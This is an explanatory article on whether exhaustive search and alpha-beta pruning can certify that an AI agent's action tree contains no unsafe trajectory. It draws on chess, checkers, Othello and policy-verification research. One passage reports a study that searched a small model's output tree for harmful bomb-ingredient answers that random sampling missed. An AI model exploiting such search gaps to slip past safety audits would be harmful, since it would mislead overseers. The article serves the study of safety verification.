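# Searching an AI Agent's Action Tree: How Far Exhaustive and Pruned Audits Can Certify Safety

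## What is an agent's action tree, and why does it grow exponentially?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking an action, receiving a response from its environment, and using that response to choose the next action. Most current agents run on a large language model, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes them as little more than language models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from the environment. The tools let an agent search a mailbox, change a file or pay an invoice, and some of these actions can't be undone. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has reason to ask beforehand whether it could do serious harm. The auditor is the person who has to answer that question.

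One way to answer is to list every course the agent's work could take and check each one. These courses form a tree because each step can be followed by several others, and each of those by several more. Chess programmers have worked with such trees since 1950 and have methods, chiefly alpha-beta pruning, for skipping branches that cannot affect the result. How much these methods help an auditor depends on the size of the tree and what the auditor wants to prove about it.

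### From a loop to a tree

An agent's environment is everything that responds to its actions: the file system, the mail server, web pages, the people who reply to its messages. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks the next action from what it has seen. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) has a convenient notation for both. After t exchanges the agent has a history

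τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)),

where a₁ is the first action, o₁ the observation that came back, and so on. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π, the policy, which depends on the task x and on the history:

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ).

We can draw this loop as a tree. The starting node, or root, is the start of the task, and it has one branch for each action the agent could take first. Each of those branches leads to a node with a branch for each response the environment could give, each response leads to a node with a branch for each possible second action, and so on until the task ends. A path from the root to a final node, or leaf, is a trajectory, one complete way for the task to go. Each node stands for a history, the sequence of actions and responses that led to it, so two trajectories that leave the files in the same condition by different routes end at different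 leaves.

The branching factor, b, is the number of branches that leave a node, or the average number if nodes differ. The depth, d, is the number of single moves along a path. Game programmers call a single move a ply. According to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986), Arthur Samuel introduced the word in a paper on machine learning. A round is one agent action followed by one environment response, or two plies, and T is the number of rounds.

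Nothing in the loop forces it to end. *AgentAssay* (2026), a work on testing agents, points out that the set of paths may be infinite for open-ended agents. Developers often set a stopping condition. Anthropic gives the example of a maximum number of iterations, which makes the tree's depth finite.

### Counting the trajectories

Suppose every node has b branches and every trajectory has d moves. One move gives b histories. Each of them continues in b ways, so two moves give b × b, and d moves give b^d trajectories. The total number of nodes, S, is the sum over all levels of the tree:

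S = 1 + b + b^2 + … + b^d.

Multiplying the sum by b shifts every term up one place, so when one subtracts S from bS everything cancels except the last term and the first. That leaves bS − S = b^(d+1) − 1, and therefore

S = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

An office agent might have 40 possible tool calls at each step, such as searching the mailbox, opening a document, editing it, sending it to somebody or booking a room. (Real tool calls carry addresses and free text, so an actual language-model agent's tree is wider.) Counting only the agent's own actions, there are 40^4 = 2.56 million sequences at 4 steps. The whole tree down to that depth has 2,625,641 nodes. Nearly all of them are on the last level, so an auditor who has checked everything except the final step has done about a fortieth of the work.

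The tree also branches on how the environment responds. Suppose each call can have 5 outcomes: it succeeds, the file is missing, the server denies access, the connection times out, or the document contains something unexpected. Each round then multiplies the number of trajectories by 40 × 5 = 200, so T rounds give 200^T trajectories.

| Rounds (T) | Action sequences alone, 40^T | With 5 responses per round, (40 × 5)^T |
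|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.56 million | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | about 10^16 | about 10^23 |
| 50 | about 10^80 | about 10^115 |

The formula b^d still holds for this tree if b is the geometric mean of the branching factors. The plies alternate between 40 and 5 branches, so b is √200, or about 14.1, and raising it to the power 2T gives the same count. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as deterministic once the agent has made its tool call, which replaces the 5 with a 1. This assumption is reasonable for a simulated mailbox but less so for the live web.

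Faster computers help very little against exponential growth. A computer that labels a million trajectories per second can label all 1.6 billion trajectories of a four-round task in 27 minutes, but it would need more than three billion years for a ten-round task. Each thousandfold increase in speed adds only about 1.3 rounds to the depth it can search in the same time, because each round multiplies the work by 200, and 200^1.3 is roughly a thousand.

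### Shannon's estimate for chess

This way of counting goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon started from about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which makes roughly 10^3 possibilities for a move by White and a reply by Black. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, so there are (10^3)^40 = 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine working through one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, which is an understatement, since the division gives about 10^106 years. The office agent's tree passes 10^120 at around 53 rounds.

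Chess is nevertheless solvable in principle. The rules end every game after finitely many moves, so a player with unlimited time could work backwards from the final positions and find out whether White can force a win. The size of the tree is the only obstacle, as it is for any agent with a cap on its steps. Shannon also estimated that chess has roughly 10^43 possible positions, far fewer than the number of variations, because many different games pass through the same position.

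Shannon's paper also distinguishes "pure" strategies, which always make the same move in the same position, from "mixed" ones, in which chance plays a part. An office agent with a pure policy takes one action after each history, so only the environment's responses branch. This shrinks the agent's tree from 200^T to 5^T trajectories, which is still about 10^35 at 50 rounds. Most deployed agents do not get even this reduction. Lin and colleagues observe that such agents almost never run "greedily", which means choosing the model's most probable output at every point. Instead, the agents sample at random from the likelier outputs, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs.

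### What an auditor can certify

To audit the tree, the auditor first needs a judge, which is a procedure for deciding which trajectories count as unsafe. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, mention that in practice the judge can be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or human moderators. For agents, the judge has to look at the whole trajectory because many failures, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), arise from the sequence of steps and do not show in the final output. For example, the office agent is allowed to open the salary file and to send a document to an outside address, but if it opens the salary file and then sends it to an outside address, that is a leak.

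Given a policy and an environment, every trajectory has a probability, the product of the probabilities of its actions and responses. The probability that a run is unsafe, p, is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that the judge labels unsafe. An auditor might hope to issue one of three kinds of certificate: a proof that no unsafe trajectory exists, a proof that p lies below some bound, or a statistical finding, with a stated confidence, that p lies below some bound.

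A proof of absence is the most demanding of these. If the tree contains every action that the agent's permissions allow, the proof holds for any policy, including one that a developer has retrained or an attacker has manipulated. But such a proof is often impossible, because the permissions themselves allow an unsafe trajectory. An office agent that can open the salary file and send mail outside the company has an unsafe trajectory in its tree however well its developers trained it, and only removing a permission eliminates that trajectory.

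The auditor can also check something narrower, which is how one fixed policy behaves. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), language models chose an action in each state of a small environment. The model and environment together formed a Markov chain, a table of states with a probability for each transition, and a model checker computed the probability of reaching given states. If that probability is exactly zero for the unsafe states, the auditor has proved that this policy never reaches them. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, puts the reach of existing verified systems at 5 to 30 actions, because the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

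With a proved bound, the auditor accepts that unsafe trajectories exist but proves a limit on their total probability. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that does this for single responses from a language model. The verifier builds a tree of possible outputs and sorts the leaves into those that satisfy a requirement, those that violate it, and those that are still incomplete. The probability of a violation is at least the total probability of the violating leaves, and at most that total plus the probability of the incomplete leaves. These bounds have no sampling error, but they apply only to the model and settings that the verifier examined. Whether a bound is low enough also depends on how heavily the agent is used. At 5,000 tasks a day, a bound of one unsafe run in 10,000 permits one every two days on average.

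A statistical bound rests on a random sample, so it can be wrong through bad luck. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives the usual kind of guarantee, that the true risk stays below the computed bound with probability at least 1 − δ. If the auditor sets δ at 0.01, up to one audit in a hundred may produce a false bound, and the auditor can't tell from the sample whether theirs did. Two certificates can therefore give the same figure for p even though one is certain and the other could be wrong by chance.

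### Why one bad trajectory outweighs many good ones

A single unsafe trajectory disproves the claim that the tree contains none. To show that the office agent can leak the salary file, an auditor needs to find only one path that does so, of at most 50 rounds, among about 10^115 paths.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the underlying idea precise in *Defining Liveness*. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", and any run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation. In the action tree, every node below an unsafe node is therefore also unsafe, so an auditor who reaches one can stop there. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happen, such as an answer to every request. No finite part of a run can refute it, since the answer might still come.

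A single unsafe trajectory disproves the claim that none exists, but it may not disprove an upper bound on p. For example, a trajectory with a probability of 10^-9 is compatible with a bound of one in 10,000. To refute that bound, the auditor has to find unsafe trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than one in 10,000.

An auditor can conclude much less from a search that finds nothing. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, used the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^16, which is a little more than the number of ten-step action sequences open to the office agent. Testing every input at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but it had to be right on every one because nobody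 knew in advance which would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This holds wherever the tests cannot cover every case. If one counts only the office agent's actions, tests can cover every four-step sequence, and 2.56 million safe results would amount to a proof.

Searching a language model's output tree can find harmful answers that random sampling misses. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of a bomb, and used a word list to identify harmful answers. They compared random sampling with a search through part of the output tree, steered towards harmful continuations, and limited each method to about a thousand generated tokens. Random sampling produced no harmful answer at any setting they tried. At one typical setting, this gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.049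 for p, the probability of a harmful answer. At that setting, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of about 6 × 10^-7. This is a lower bound on p, because the unexplored part of the tree can only add to it. The result proves that the model can produce a harmful answer but gives no upper bound on p.

Lin and colleagues found the same thing with agents. They selected 16 prompts on which four models had each behaved safely in the ordinary test, a single greedy run, and then searched for other trajectories the models could produce. For Llama-3.1 70B, the judge labelled an average of 88% of the trajectories safe and the other 12% unsafe.

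Measuring how much of the tree a search has covered does not show that the rest is safe. *AgentAssay* defines coverage as the number of distinct decision paths seen so far divided by the number of feasible ones, but the denominator is generally intractable to compute, so testers have to estimate it. Even with an exact denominator, the search could miss a harmful sequence. A million different ten-step action sequences make up about one ten-billionth of those open to the office agent, and all of them could be safe while one of the others leaks the salary file.

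## How much searching does alpha-beta pruning save?

Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess program prove which of its moves is best without looking at most of the tree below them. At best, it halves the exponent in b^d, which can reduce 10^16 final positions to about 200 million. The number of positions searched still grows exponentially, and how close a program comes to the best case depends mainly on the order in which it tries the moves.

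### Minimax on a small tree

Alpha-beta pruning is a faster way to do an older calculation called minimax. Minimax applies to two players with exactly opposed interests, so that a single number can score the result for both. By convention the player who wants a high number is Max and the player who wants a low one is Min. Suppose Max has three moves, Min has three replies to each of them, and the game then ends with one of these scores:

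| Max's move | Scores after Min's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 9, 7 | 5 |
| B | 3, 8, 6 | 3 |
| C | 7, 6, 9 | 6 |

The calculation works backwards from the leaves. After A, Min chooses the reply that scores 5, the lowest of the three, so A is worth 5. Max could get 9 from A only if Min blundered. In the same way, B is worth 3 and C is worth 6. Max picks C because it has the highest value. The minimax value of the tree, which is the result when both sides play their best, is therefore 6. In a deeper tree, the program repeats this step at every level up to the root, taking the minimum where Min is to move and the maximum where Max is to move.

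Plain minimax reads all nine leaves here. With b moves at every node and d plies it reads b^d.

### Why a cutoff is safe

Alpha-beta pruning also reads the leaves from left to right, but it keeps track of what each player can already force. The three leaves under A show that Max has a move worth 5. The first reply under B scores 3, so Min can hold B to 3 or less. Max already has 5 and will not choose B whatever the other two replies score, even if one scores −100. The program therefore skips both leaves, which is called a cutoff, and moves on to C. It has to read all three leaves there because every reply scores more than 5. In total it reads seven leaves and finds the same move and value as minimax.

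The method is named after two numbers that the program carries down the tree. Alpha (α) is the highest result that Max can already force on the way to the current node, and beta (β) is the lowest that Min can. α starts at minus infinity and β at plus infinity. A better move for Max raises α, and a better reply for Min lowers β. The program leaves a node as soon as α is at least β. At B, α was 5 and the first reply lowered β to 3, so the program left B.

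Baudet (1977), in *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, calls a cutoff like the one at B "shallow" because the bound came from just above. A "deep" cutoff uses a bound from further up. Suppose Max can already force a score of 5 with one move, and the program is examining a second move. After that second move, Min replies, Max moves, and Min then has a reply that scores 2. If best play after the second move doesn't reach this last position, its value doesn't matter. If it does, the second move is worth at most 2, and Max prefers the 5. Either way, the program can skip Min's remaining replies there. In Baudet's example, a tree with two moves per node and four plies, alpha-beta pruning examines 8 of the 16 leaves and 19 of the 31 nodes.

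When the program cuts off a branch, it has only a bound on that branch's value. After the first reply to B, for example, it has proved that B is worth at most 3, but it never computes the exact value. Baudet points out that the values the procedure assigns to inner nodes can differ from their minimax values, although the root's value is always correct.

### The best case and the worst case

The number of cutoffs depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it tries C first, it reads three leaves and finds 6. It can then reject A, which scores 5, and B, which scores 3, after one leaf each, for a total of five leaves. If it tries B first, then A, then C, each move scores higher than the last, so no cutoff occurs and the program reads all nine leaves. The order of the replies also matters. After C, the program can reject A after one leaf if it reads the 5 first, but it needs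 all three leaves if the 5 comes last.

Any method must check at least five leaves to prove that this tree's value is 6. Proving that Max can get at least 6 takes three leaves, because it requires checking every reply to one of Max's moves. Proving that Min can hold Max to 6 also takes three, one reply to each of Max's moves. The two sets share the leaf that both players reach with best play, so the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

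Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the general bound for a uniform tree, which has b moves at every node and all its leaves at depth d. (Slagle and Dixon had published the same count for alpha-beta pruning in 1969.) A strategy for Max fixes one move wherever Max is to play and allows for all b replies wherever Min is. If Max moves first, Min moves at half the plies, rounded down, so Max's strategy has b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. Min's strategy has b^⌈d/2⌉, with the half rounded up. Again they share one leaf, and the smallest possible number is

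b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1.

The part of the tree that contains these leaves is the minimal tree. In the worst case the program examines all b^d leaves. For b = 40, the number of tool calls open to the office agent and slightly more than the usual number of moves in chess, the two cases compare as follows:

| Depth (d) | All leaves, 40^d | Best case with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 79 |
| 4 | 2.56 million | 3,199 |
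| 5 | 102.4 million | 65,599 |
| 6 | 4.1 billion | 127,999 |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10^12 | 5.1 million |
| 10 | 1.05 × 10^16 | 205 million |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10^32 | 2.1 × 10^16 |

(The Chess Programming Wiki has a similar table for 40 moves per position, but its best case for depth 5, 65,569, is a slip for 65,599.)

At 10 plies, a computer that reads a million leaves per second would need about 330 years for the full tree and under three and a half minutes for the minimal one. But at 20 plies, the minimal tree is about twice as large as the full tree was at 10. In general, the best case has roughly 2 × b^(d/2) leaves, so the same amount of work reaches almost twice the depth. Growth is still exponential, because each extra ply multiplies the best case by √b on average, which is 6.3 for b = 40. Shannon's 10^120 variations of chess would shrink to about 10^60 in the best case.

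The best case also requires the program to try the best move first at every node, but finding the best moves is the purpose of the search. The size of the minimal tree therefore measures the work needed to check an existing proof, and finding that proof takes more work.

### When the order is random

Baudet worked out the average number of leaves that alpha-beta pruning examines when the program has no information about which moves are good and the leaf scores are independent random numbers, all different. For large depths d, this number grows like w^d, where w is an effective width that Baudet proved is of order b/ln b. Moore and Knuth had already shown this for a simpler version of the method without deep cutoffs, so Baudet's result also confirmed their guess that deep cutoffs make little difference.

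Pearl, in *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, found the exact width. One solves x^b + x = 1 for the positive number x, and the width is x/(1 − x). For b = 2 this gives 1.618, the golden ratio, against 1.414 in the best case. For b = 40 it gives about 14.2, which lies between the best case of 6.3 and the worst case of 40. (The expression b/ln b itself gives 10.8. It describes how the width grows and is not accurate at this size.)

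At ten plies, a width of 14.2 gives roughly 3 × 10^11 leaves, which take about four days to search at a million per second. By Pearl's rule of thumb, pruning lets a program search about 4/3 as deep as exhaustive minimax in the same time when the leaves are randomly ordered. For b = 40 the gain is slightly larger, from 10 plies to about 14. Pearl also proved that alpha-beta is asymptotically the best of all methods that work through the leaves in a fixed direction, so a cleverer fixed order cannot help if the scores are random.

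These results change if the leaves can take only a few scores, such as win, loss and draw. Pearl cites a width of √b, the same as in the best case, for almost all trees of this kind. But Baudet showed that with two possible scores, a particular mix of them brings the width back up to order b/ln b.

### What game programs achieve

In real games the scores are far from random, and programs have good ways to guess which move to try first. The most important is iterative deepening. The program searches to one ply, then two, then three, and at each node it first tries the best move found there by the previous search. Repeating the shallower searches adds little work because most of a tree's nodes are on its last level. Programs also give priority to moves that have often caused cutoffs elsewhere in the tree.

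In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how well move ordering works in three tournament programs: Phoenix for chess, Keyano for Othello and Chinook for checkers. The average number of moves in a position was about 35 in chess, 10 in Othello and 3 in checkers, where players must capture when they can. They searched 20 test positions for each game, to 9 plies in chess and Othello and 17 in checkers. At nodes where a cutoff occurred, they recorded how often the first move tried had caused it. High in the tree, where earlier searches had supplied a best move, the rate was over 90 to 95%. Near the leaves it fell to roughly 90% for Phoenix and Chinook and 75% for Keyano. Poor ordering adds the most work near the leaves because most nodes are there.

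Plaat and colleagues ran each search again with the best moves from the first run already in memory, to find out how much work was unavoidable. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta pruning visits only the minimal tree. The real programs came within a small factor of this ideal, in line with earlier reports of 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum for chess programs. They did noticeably worse at even depths than at odd ones. In the table for b = 40, the best case only doubles from ply 5 to ply 6, because one good reply is enough at most of the new nodes. A program that tries a bad reply first loses that saving, which may explain the difference.

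Plaat and colleagues then measured a saving that the formula leaves out, which comes from transpositions, or different move sequences that lead to the same position. In chess, moving a knight and then a bishop often gives the same position as moving the bishop first. Programs store searched positions in a transposition table so that they can reuse the results. Reusing results shrank perfectly ordered searches by a factor of 4 in chess at depth 9 and by a factor of 9 in checkers at depth 15. Othello gained less because a single move can flip discs all over the board, so the order of moves usually matters.

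Both factors correspond to reducing the tree's width by about 14% at each ply, within the 10 to 20% range that Plaat and colleagues give for the two games. The saving compounds with depth, so if it stayed at 14% per ply, the factor of 4 in chess would become 16 at depth 18.

Real trees are also uneven, which allows a further saving. When two moves at a node would both cause a cutoff, one may need a far smaller search than the other. In chess, for example, a series of checks leaves the opponent only a few replies to each. When Plaat and colleagues chose the cutoff that needed the smallest search at every node and ignored transpositions, the minimal tree shrank by a factor of 1.16 in chess at depth 5, 1.5 in Othello at depth 7, and between 4 and 5 in checkers at depths 9 and 10. They could not do the same with transpositions included, because the size of one part of the search then depends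 on which other parts the program has already searched, and finding the smallest proof would mean checking every possible proof.

They concluded that the uniform tree is unsuitable for predicting how such searches perform in real applications. So b^(d/2) is a poor estimate of the work in a particular environment, even if b is the correct average branching factor. The work can change by orders of magnitude depending on how many action sequences lead to the same state and how unevenly the branches are spread, so an auditor has to measure both.

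### Checkers and Othello

A chess program stops at some depth and estimates who is ahead. To solve a game, the search has to reach positions whose results are certain. Researchers call a game weakly solved if they know the value of the starting position and have a practical strategy that achieves it against any opponent. The strategy has to cover every move the opponent might make, but only one good move for its own side in each position. A game is strongly solved if they know the value of every position that legal moves can reach, including positions that arise only after both players have blundered.

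Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta weakly solved checkers in 2007, 18 years after they began. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The University of Alberta's *Solving Checkers* lists their papers on the work, from 1996 onwards.

Schaeffer's team worked from both ends of the game. From the end, they calculated the result of every position with one piece on the board, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. Each move leads either to a position with fewer pieces, whose result is already in the database, or to one with the same number, and the computer resolves those positions together. The databases held 3.9 × 10^13 positions in 237 gigabytes. From the start, a second program tracked the unfinished proof, picked the positions whose results would advance it with the least effort, and passed them to solvers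 that used alpha-beta pruning and a related method. This forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, about one for every five million in the game.

Pruning alone would not have been enough. The team estimated how large a search would be without the databases, generously assuming perfect move ordering and a 70-ply game in which 47 plies offered a choice of eight moves and the rest were forced captures. The full tree would have 8^47 leaves. Halving the exponent reduces that to about 10^21, still more than a computer of the time could search in a lifetime. The databases helped because captures quickly bring most lines down to ten pieces, where the search can stop.

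Tournament players draw the first three moves at random from about 300 possible openings. More than 100 of these duplicate others by transposition, and after alpha-beta pruning the team had to solve only 19. For these 19 openings, their solvers ran a separate search on each of 15.1 million positions. The completed proof needed only 3.3 million of these positions, but nobody could have known in advance that the other four fifths were unnecessary.

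Othello is much larger. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) cites estimates of 10^28 possible positions and 10^58 possible game records, the latter based on about ten possible moves per position over 58 moves. Like checkers, it turned out to be a draw with perfect play. Takizawa began by listing the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images and rotations as the same, and used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each. Takizawa then selected 2,587 of these positions whose estimates, if all correct, would prove that the game is a draw. Proving the estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion later positions, with 36 squares still empty. Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total, or around a billion for each one it had to solve. At the speed Takizawa reports, one 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed over 1,300 years.

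The formula for a uniform tree overestimates the size of the proof's search by a factor of about 10^11. With ten moves at each of 58 plies, it gives a best case for alpha-beta pruning of 2 × 10^29 leaves, which is more than the number of positions in the game. Takizawa had also expected a larger search, based on earlier predictions, and attributes the difference to how the search was set up.

The proof needs the real value of every position it depends on, including those where the estimate suggests that one side is obviously winning. Takizawa found that much of the computing time went into these positions, and that Edax took a long time to settle some of them. Skipping them would have saved time but produced only a "pseudo-solution".

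Takizawa's program, being only a weak solution, also has a gap: it never loses from the start of the game, but if its opponent blunders, it may draw where it could have won. Takizawa's later paper, *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), proposed a standard between weak and strong solutions. It requires the exact value of every position that can arise while at least one player has made only best moves, and so covers every mistake by a single player. In an idealised tree with perfect move ordering, this takes at most on the order of d times as much work as the best case of alpha-beta pruning. Takizawa met the standard for Othello on a 6 × 6 board. An attempt to list all reachable positions of that game, as a strong solution requires, ran out of storage after 4 × 10^12 positions.

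Full-size Othello is still the largest game solved, and chess remains open. Later work has extended the method to smaller games and found the same exponential limit. Siefke (2026) weakly solved Konane, a Hawaiian game of jumping captures, on all boards up to 7 × 7, but had to stop the 8 × 7 and 8 × 8 searches after 21 days without a result. Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2026), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, spread a search over 1,024 processor cores and made it 333 times faster. They used it to settle 42 new positions of Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game, nearly doubling the number of known results. In a tree with 40 moves per node and perfect ordering, the same speedup would let a search go only about three plies deeper.

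### When the same position has two values

A transposition table gives correct results only if the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it. Othello meets this condition because every move fills a square, so no position can occur twice in a game, and the board and the player to move determine everything that can follow. Checkers and chess are harder because pieces can move back and forth, and repeated positions can end the game in a draw.

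Suppose, for simplicity, that a game is drawn as soon as any position recurs. The search reaches a position Q, where Black has a winning move, but it must also examine Black's other moves, one of which leads to a position P. From P, White can return to Q and draw by repetition, so the program stores P as a draw. Later it reaches P by a route that didn't pass through Q. White's move to Q now repeats nothing, and Black goes on to win. If White has nothing better, P is lost for White on this route, but the table still lists it as a draw. A program that reuses the stored value can carry the error up to the root.

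Game programmers call this the graph-history interaction problem. One remedy is to make the history part of the position. Takizawa (2024) defines a position to include any repetition counters the rules require. In *Tactics versus strategies*, Hamkins (2025) asks how little information is enough in chess, and the candidates include more than the pieces on the board. A player may castle only if the king and the rook have not moved. The right to capture a pawn en passant lasts for one move. The fifty-move rule requires a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the threefold repetition rule requires a record of earlier positions.

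The first three of these add little to each position. But when a position includes a record of earlier positions, two routes to the same board usually count as two positions, and the program can no longer merge them. If every position included its complete history, no two nodes would be the same, and the program would have to search the full tree. Schaeffer's team therefore developed an algorithm for checkers that handles draws by repetition correctly and still merges other positions. An auditor who wants to merge an agent's histories has a similar problem, because the office agent's files can be in the same condition whether or not it has read the salary file.

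### What made these proofs possible

The checkers and Othello proofs depended on several properties of the games, the most basic being fixed rules. Fixed rules let a program generate every legal move in a position and be certain it has missed none. Cutoffs depend on this. When the program skips a move, it relies on the opponent really being able to make the reply it found, and when it claims that a player has nothing better, it relies on having listed all of that player's moves.

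In both games, each player also sees the whole position (perfect information) and chance plays no part, so each position has one minimax value that the program can store. Games with dice or hidden cards would need a different calculation.

The search must also reach positions whose outcomes are certain. An Othello game has at most 60 moves that place a disc, and Takizawa's proof follows lines to the end. In checkers, the databases provided known results well before the end of the game. In most chess positions, programs can't search far enough to reach a known result, so they stop at some depth and estimate the value of the board. Alpha-beta pruning still computes the correct minimax value from these estimates, but the result at the root is then an estimate too.

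Finally, the judge has to be exact and fast. In Othello it counts the discs, which takes almost no time and is never wrong. Takizawa reports that Edax searched about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of a processor core. A language model could easily take a full second to read and assess each position. At that speed, a million machines working in parallel would have needed about 48,000 years for the Othello proof.

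## Can pruning be used to prove that an agent is safe?

Alpha-beta pruning can help an auditor prove that a safe way to do a task exists, but it is almost no help in proving that a particular agent always acts safely. In the small tree in the previous section, the program abandoned Max's move B after a single reply because Max had a better move elsewhere, so it never checked whether another reply scored −100. This is harmless in chess, since Max will not play B. But an agent under audit might play B, and the auditor would then have certified a value of 6 for an agent that could end up with −100.

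### One move for one side, every reply for the other

A cutoff is valid in a game because a player needs only one good move. The minimal tree therefore contains just one strategy for each player, which fixes that player's moves and covers every reply by the opponent. According to *A different take on the best-first game tree pruning algorithms* (2019), the value of a strategy for Max is the lowest score among its leaves, because Max's moves are already fixed and only Min still has choices.

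An audit often needs only two scores, safe and unsafe, which make the action tree an AND/OR tree. *A Minimax Algorithm Better than Alpha-Beta?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1995) traces the idea of a strategy as part of a tree to AND/OR trees. An OR node is safe if at least one of its branches is safe, and an AND node is safe only if all of them are. If the auditor wants a guarantee against every response, the environment's nodes are AND nodes. The agent's nodes can be either kind, depending on what the auditor asks.

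Take the office agent with 40 actions, 5 responses and 10 rounds, and suppose that the judge labels only complete trajectories:

| The auditor's question | Agent's nodes | Environment's nodes | Fewest leaves that prove "yes" | Fewest leaves that prove "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does some safe policy exist? | OR, 40 branches | AND, 5 branches | 5^10, or 9.8 million | 40^10, or about 10^16 |
| Is this fixed, deterministic agent always safe? | 1 branch | AND, 5 branches | 5^10, or 9.8 million | 1 |
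| Is an agent that might take any action always safe? | AND, 40 branches | AND, 5 branches | 200^10, or about 10^23 | 1 |

These counts come from the structure of the minimal tree, not from measurements. A proof of "yes" needs every branch at each AND node and one branch at each OR node, and a proof of "no" needs the reverse. An auditor who also wants to know the probability of an unsafe trajectory cannot get it from a tree of yes-or-no labels.

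### Does some safe policy exist?

This question resembles chess because the auditor chooses the agent's actions. After each history, the auditor needs to find only one action that stays safe under all five responses. If the auditor guesses such an action correctly every time, the search checks 9.8 million leaves. That takes about ten seconds at a million leaves per second, or 113 days with a judge that needs one second per trajectory. Wrong guesses add work, and in the worst case the auditor searches the whole tree.

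*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) studies this question for environments in which one action can have several outcomes. It defines a state as safe if some policy, starting there, avoids every failure whatever the outcomes. In the best case, two of the methods it analyses take time proportional to the number of states that the smallest safe policy can reach. No method can do better, because a proof has to check that none of those states is a failure. Schmalz and Jain's own method settled almost all of their test problems within a second, because a safe policy was usually easy to guess. Another method worked backwards from the failures, much as the checkers databases did from the end of the game, and ran out of memory because there were too many failures to list.

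A "yes" can help an auditor find where an agent went wrong, though it does not certify any existing agent. Schmalz and Jain define a fault as an action that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. If the office agent opens the salary file and then mails it to an outside address, the auditor can check whether a safe policy still existed after the file was open. If so, the fault came later, probably when the agent sent the mail.

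The safe policy may also be useless. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, five small models had to cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. Four of them fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, while Mistral 7B never did. But Mistral's policy could reach only four cells, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. This is consistent with always answering "up", which makes the agent slide back and forth along the top edge. An auditor should therefore ask for a policy that finishes the task safely. Dantas and colleagues measure the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely.

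### Is this particular agent always safe?

A deterministic agent takes one action after each history, so 39 of the 40 branches at each of its nodes disappear. This leaves 5^10 (about 9.8 million) trajectories, the same number as in the best case for finding a safe policy. Here, though, they make up the entire tree, and pruning cannot remove any of them, because the last trajectory could be unsafe even if the auditor has found all the others safe. Any safety proof that relies only on labelling trajectories must therefore include them all.

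Work on verifying fixed policies has the same structure. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines a policy as safe over many steps if no trajectory reaches an unsafe state. *COOL-MC* (2026), which checks policies for maintaining a network of bridges, combines the policy and its environment into a Markov chain. The tool that checked Mistral does the same. It queries the language model for an action in each state and adds only the states that action can lead to. This removes the actions the agent would not take but keeps every possible response from the environment.

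The tool spends most of its time querying the model. In a simulated stock market, it took 678 seconds for the 691 states that Llama 3.2 3B could reach, or about one second per state. The office agent has to choose an action at 2.4 million points in its tree, so at that speed the queries alone would take four weeks.

The count of 9.8 million also depends on the agent being deterministic. If it might take either of two actions at each step, the tree has 10^10 trajectories, about a thousand times as many. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained an agent with a stochastic policy to climb a wall while avoiding falling objects. When they followed only the most probable action in each state, they found 8,192 reachable states and a collision probability of 0. When they included every action with a probability above zero, they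 found 40,960 states and a collision probability of 1. (The test had no time limit, so small risks at each step could add up to certainty.) The first result is correct for a deterministic version of the agent, but an auditor who applied it to the trained agent would badly underestimate the risk of collision.

In all three environments, the random policy could reach as many states as an agent free to do anything. Knowing the policy did reduce the number of transitions between states, by 28 to 42% in the goal-reaching and collision tests.

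### Would any agent be safe?

To stay valid after retraining or an attack on the agent, a certificate has to cover every permitted action, and covering them all raises the number of leaves to 200^10.

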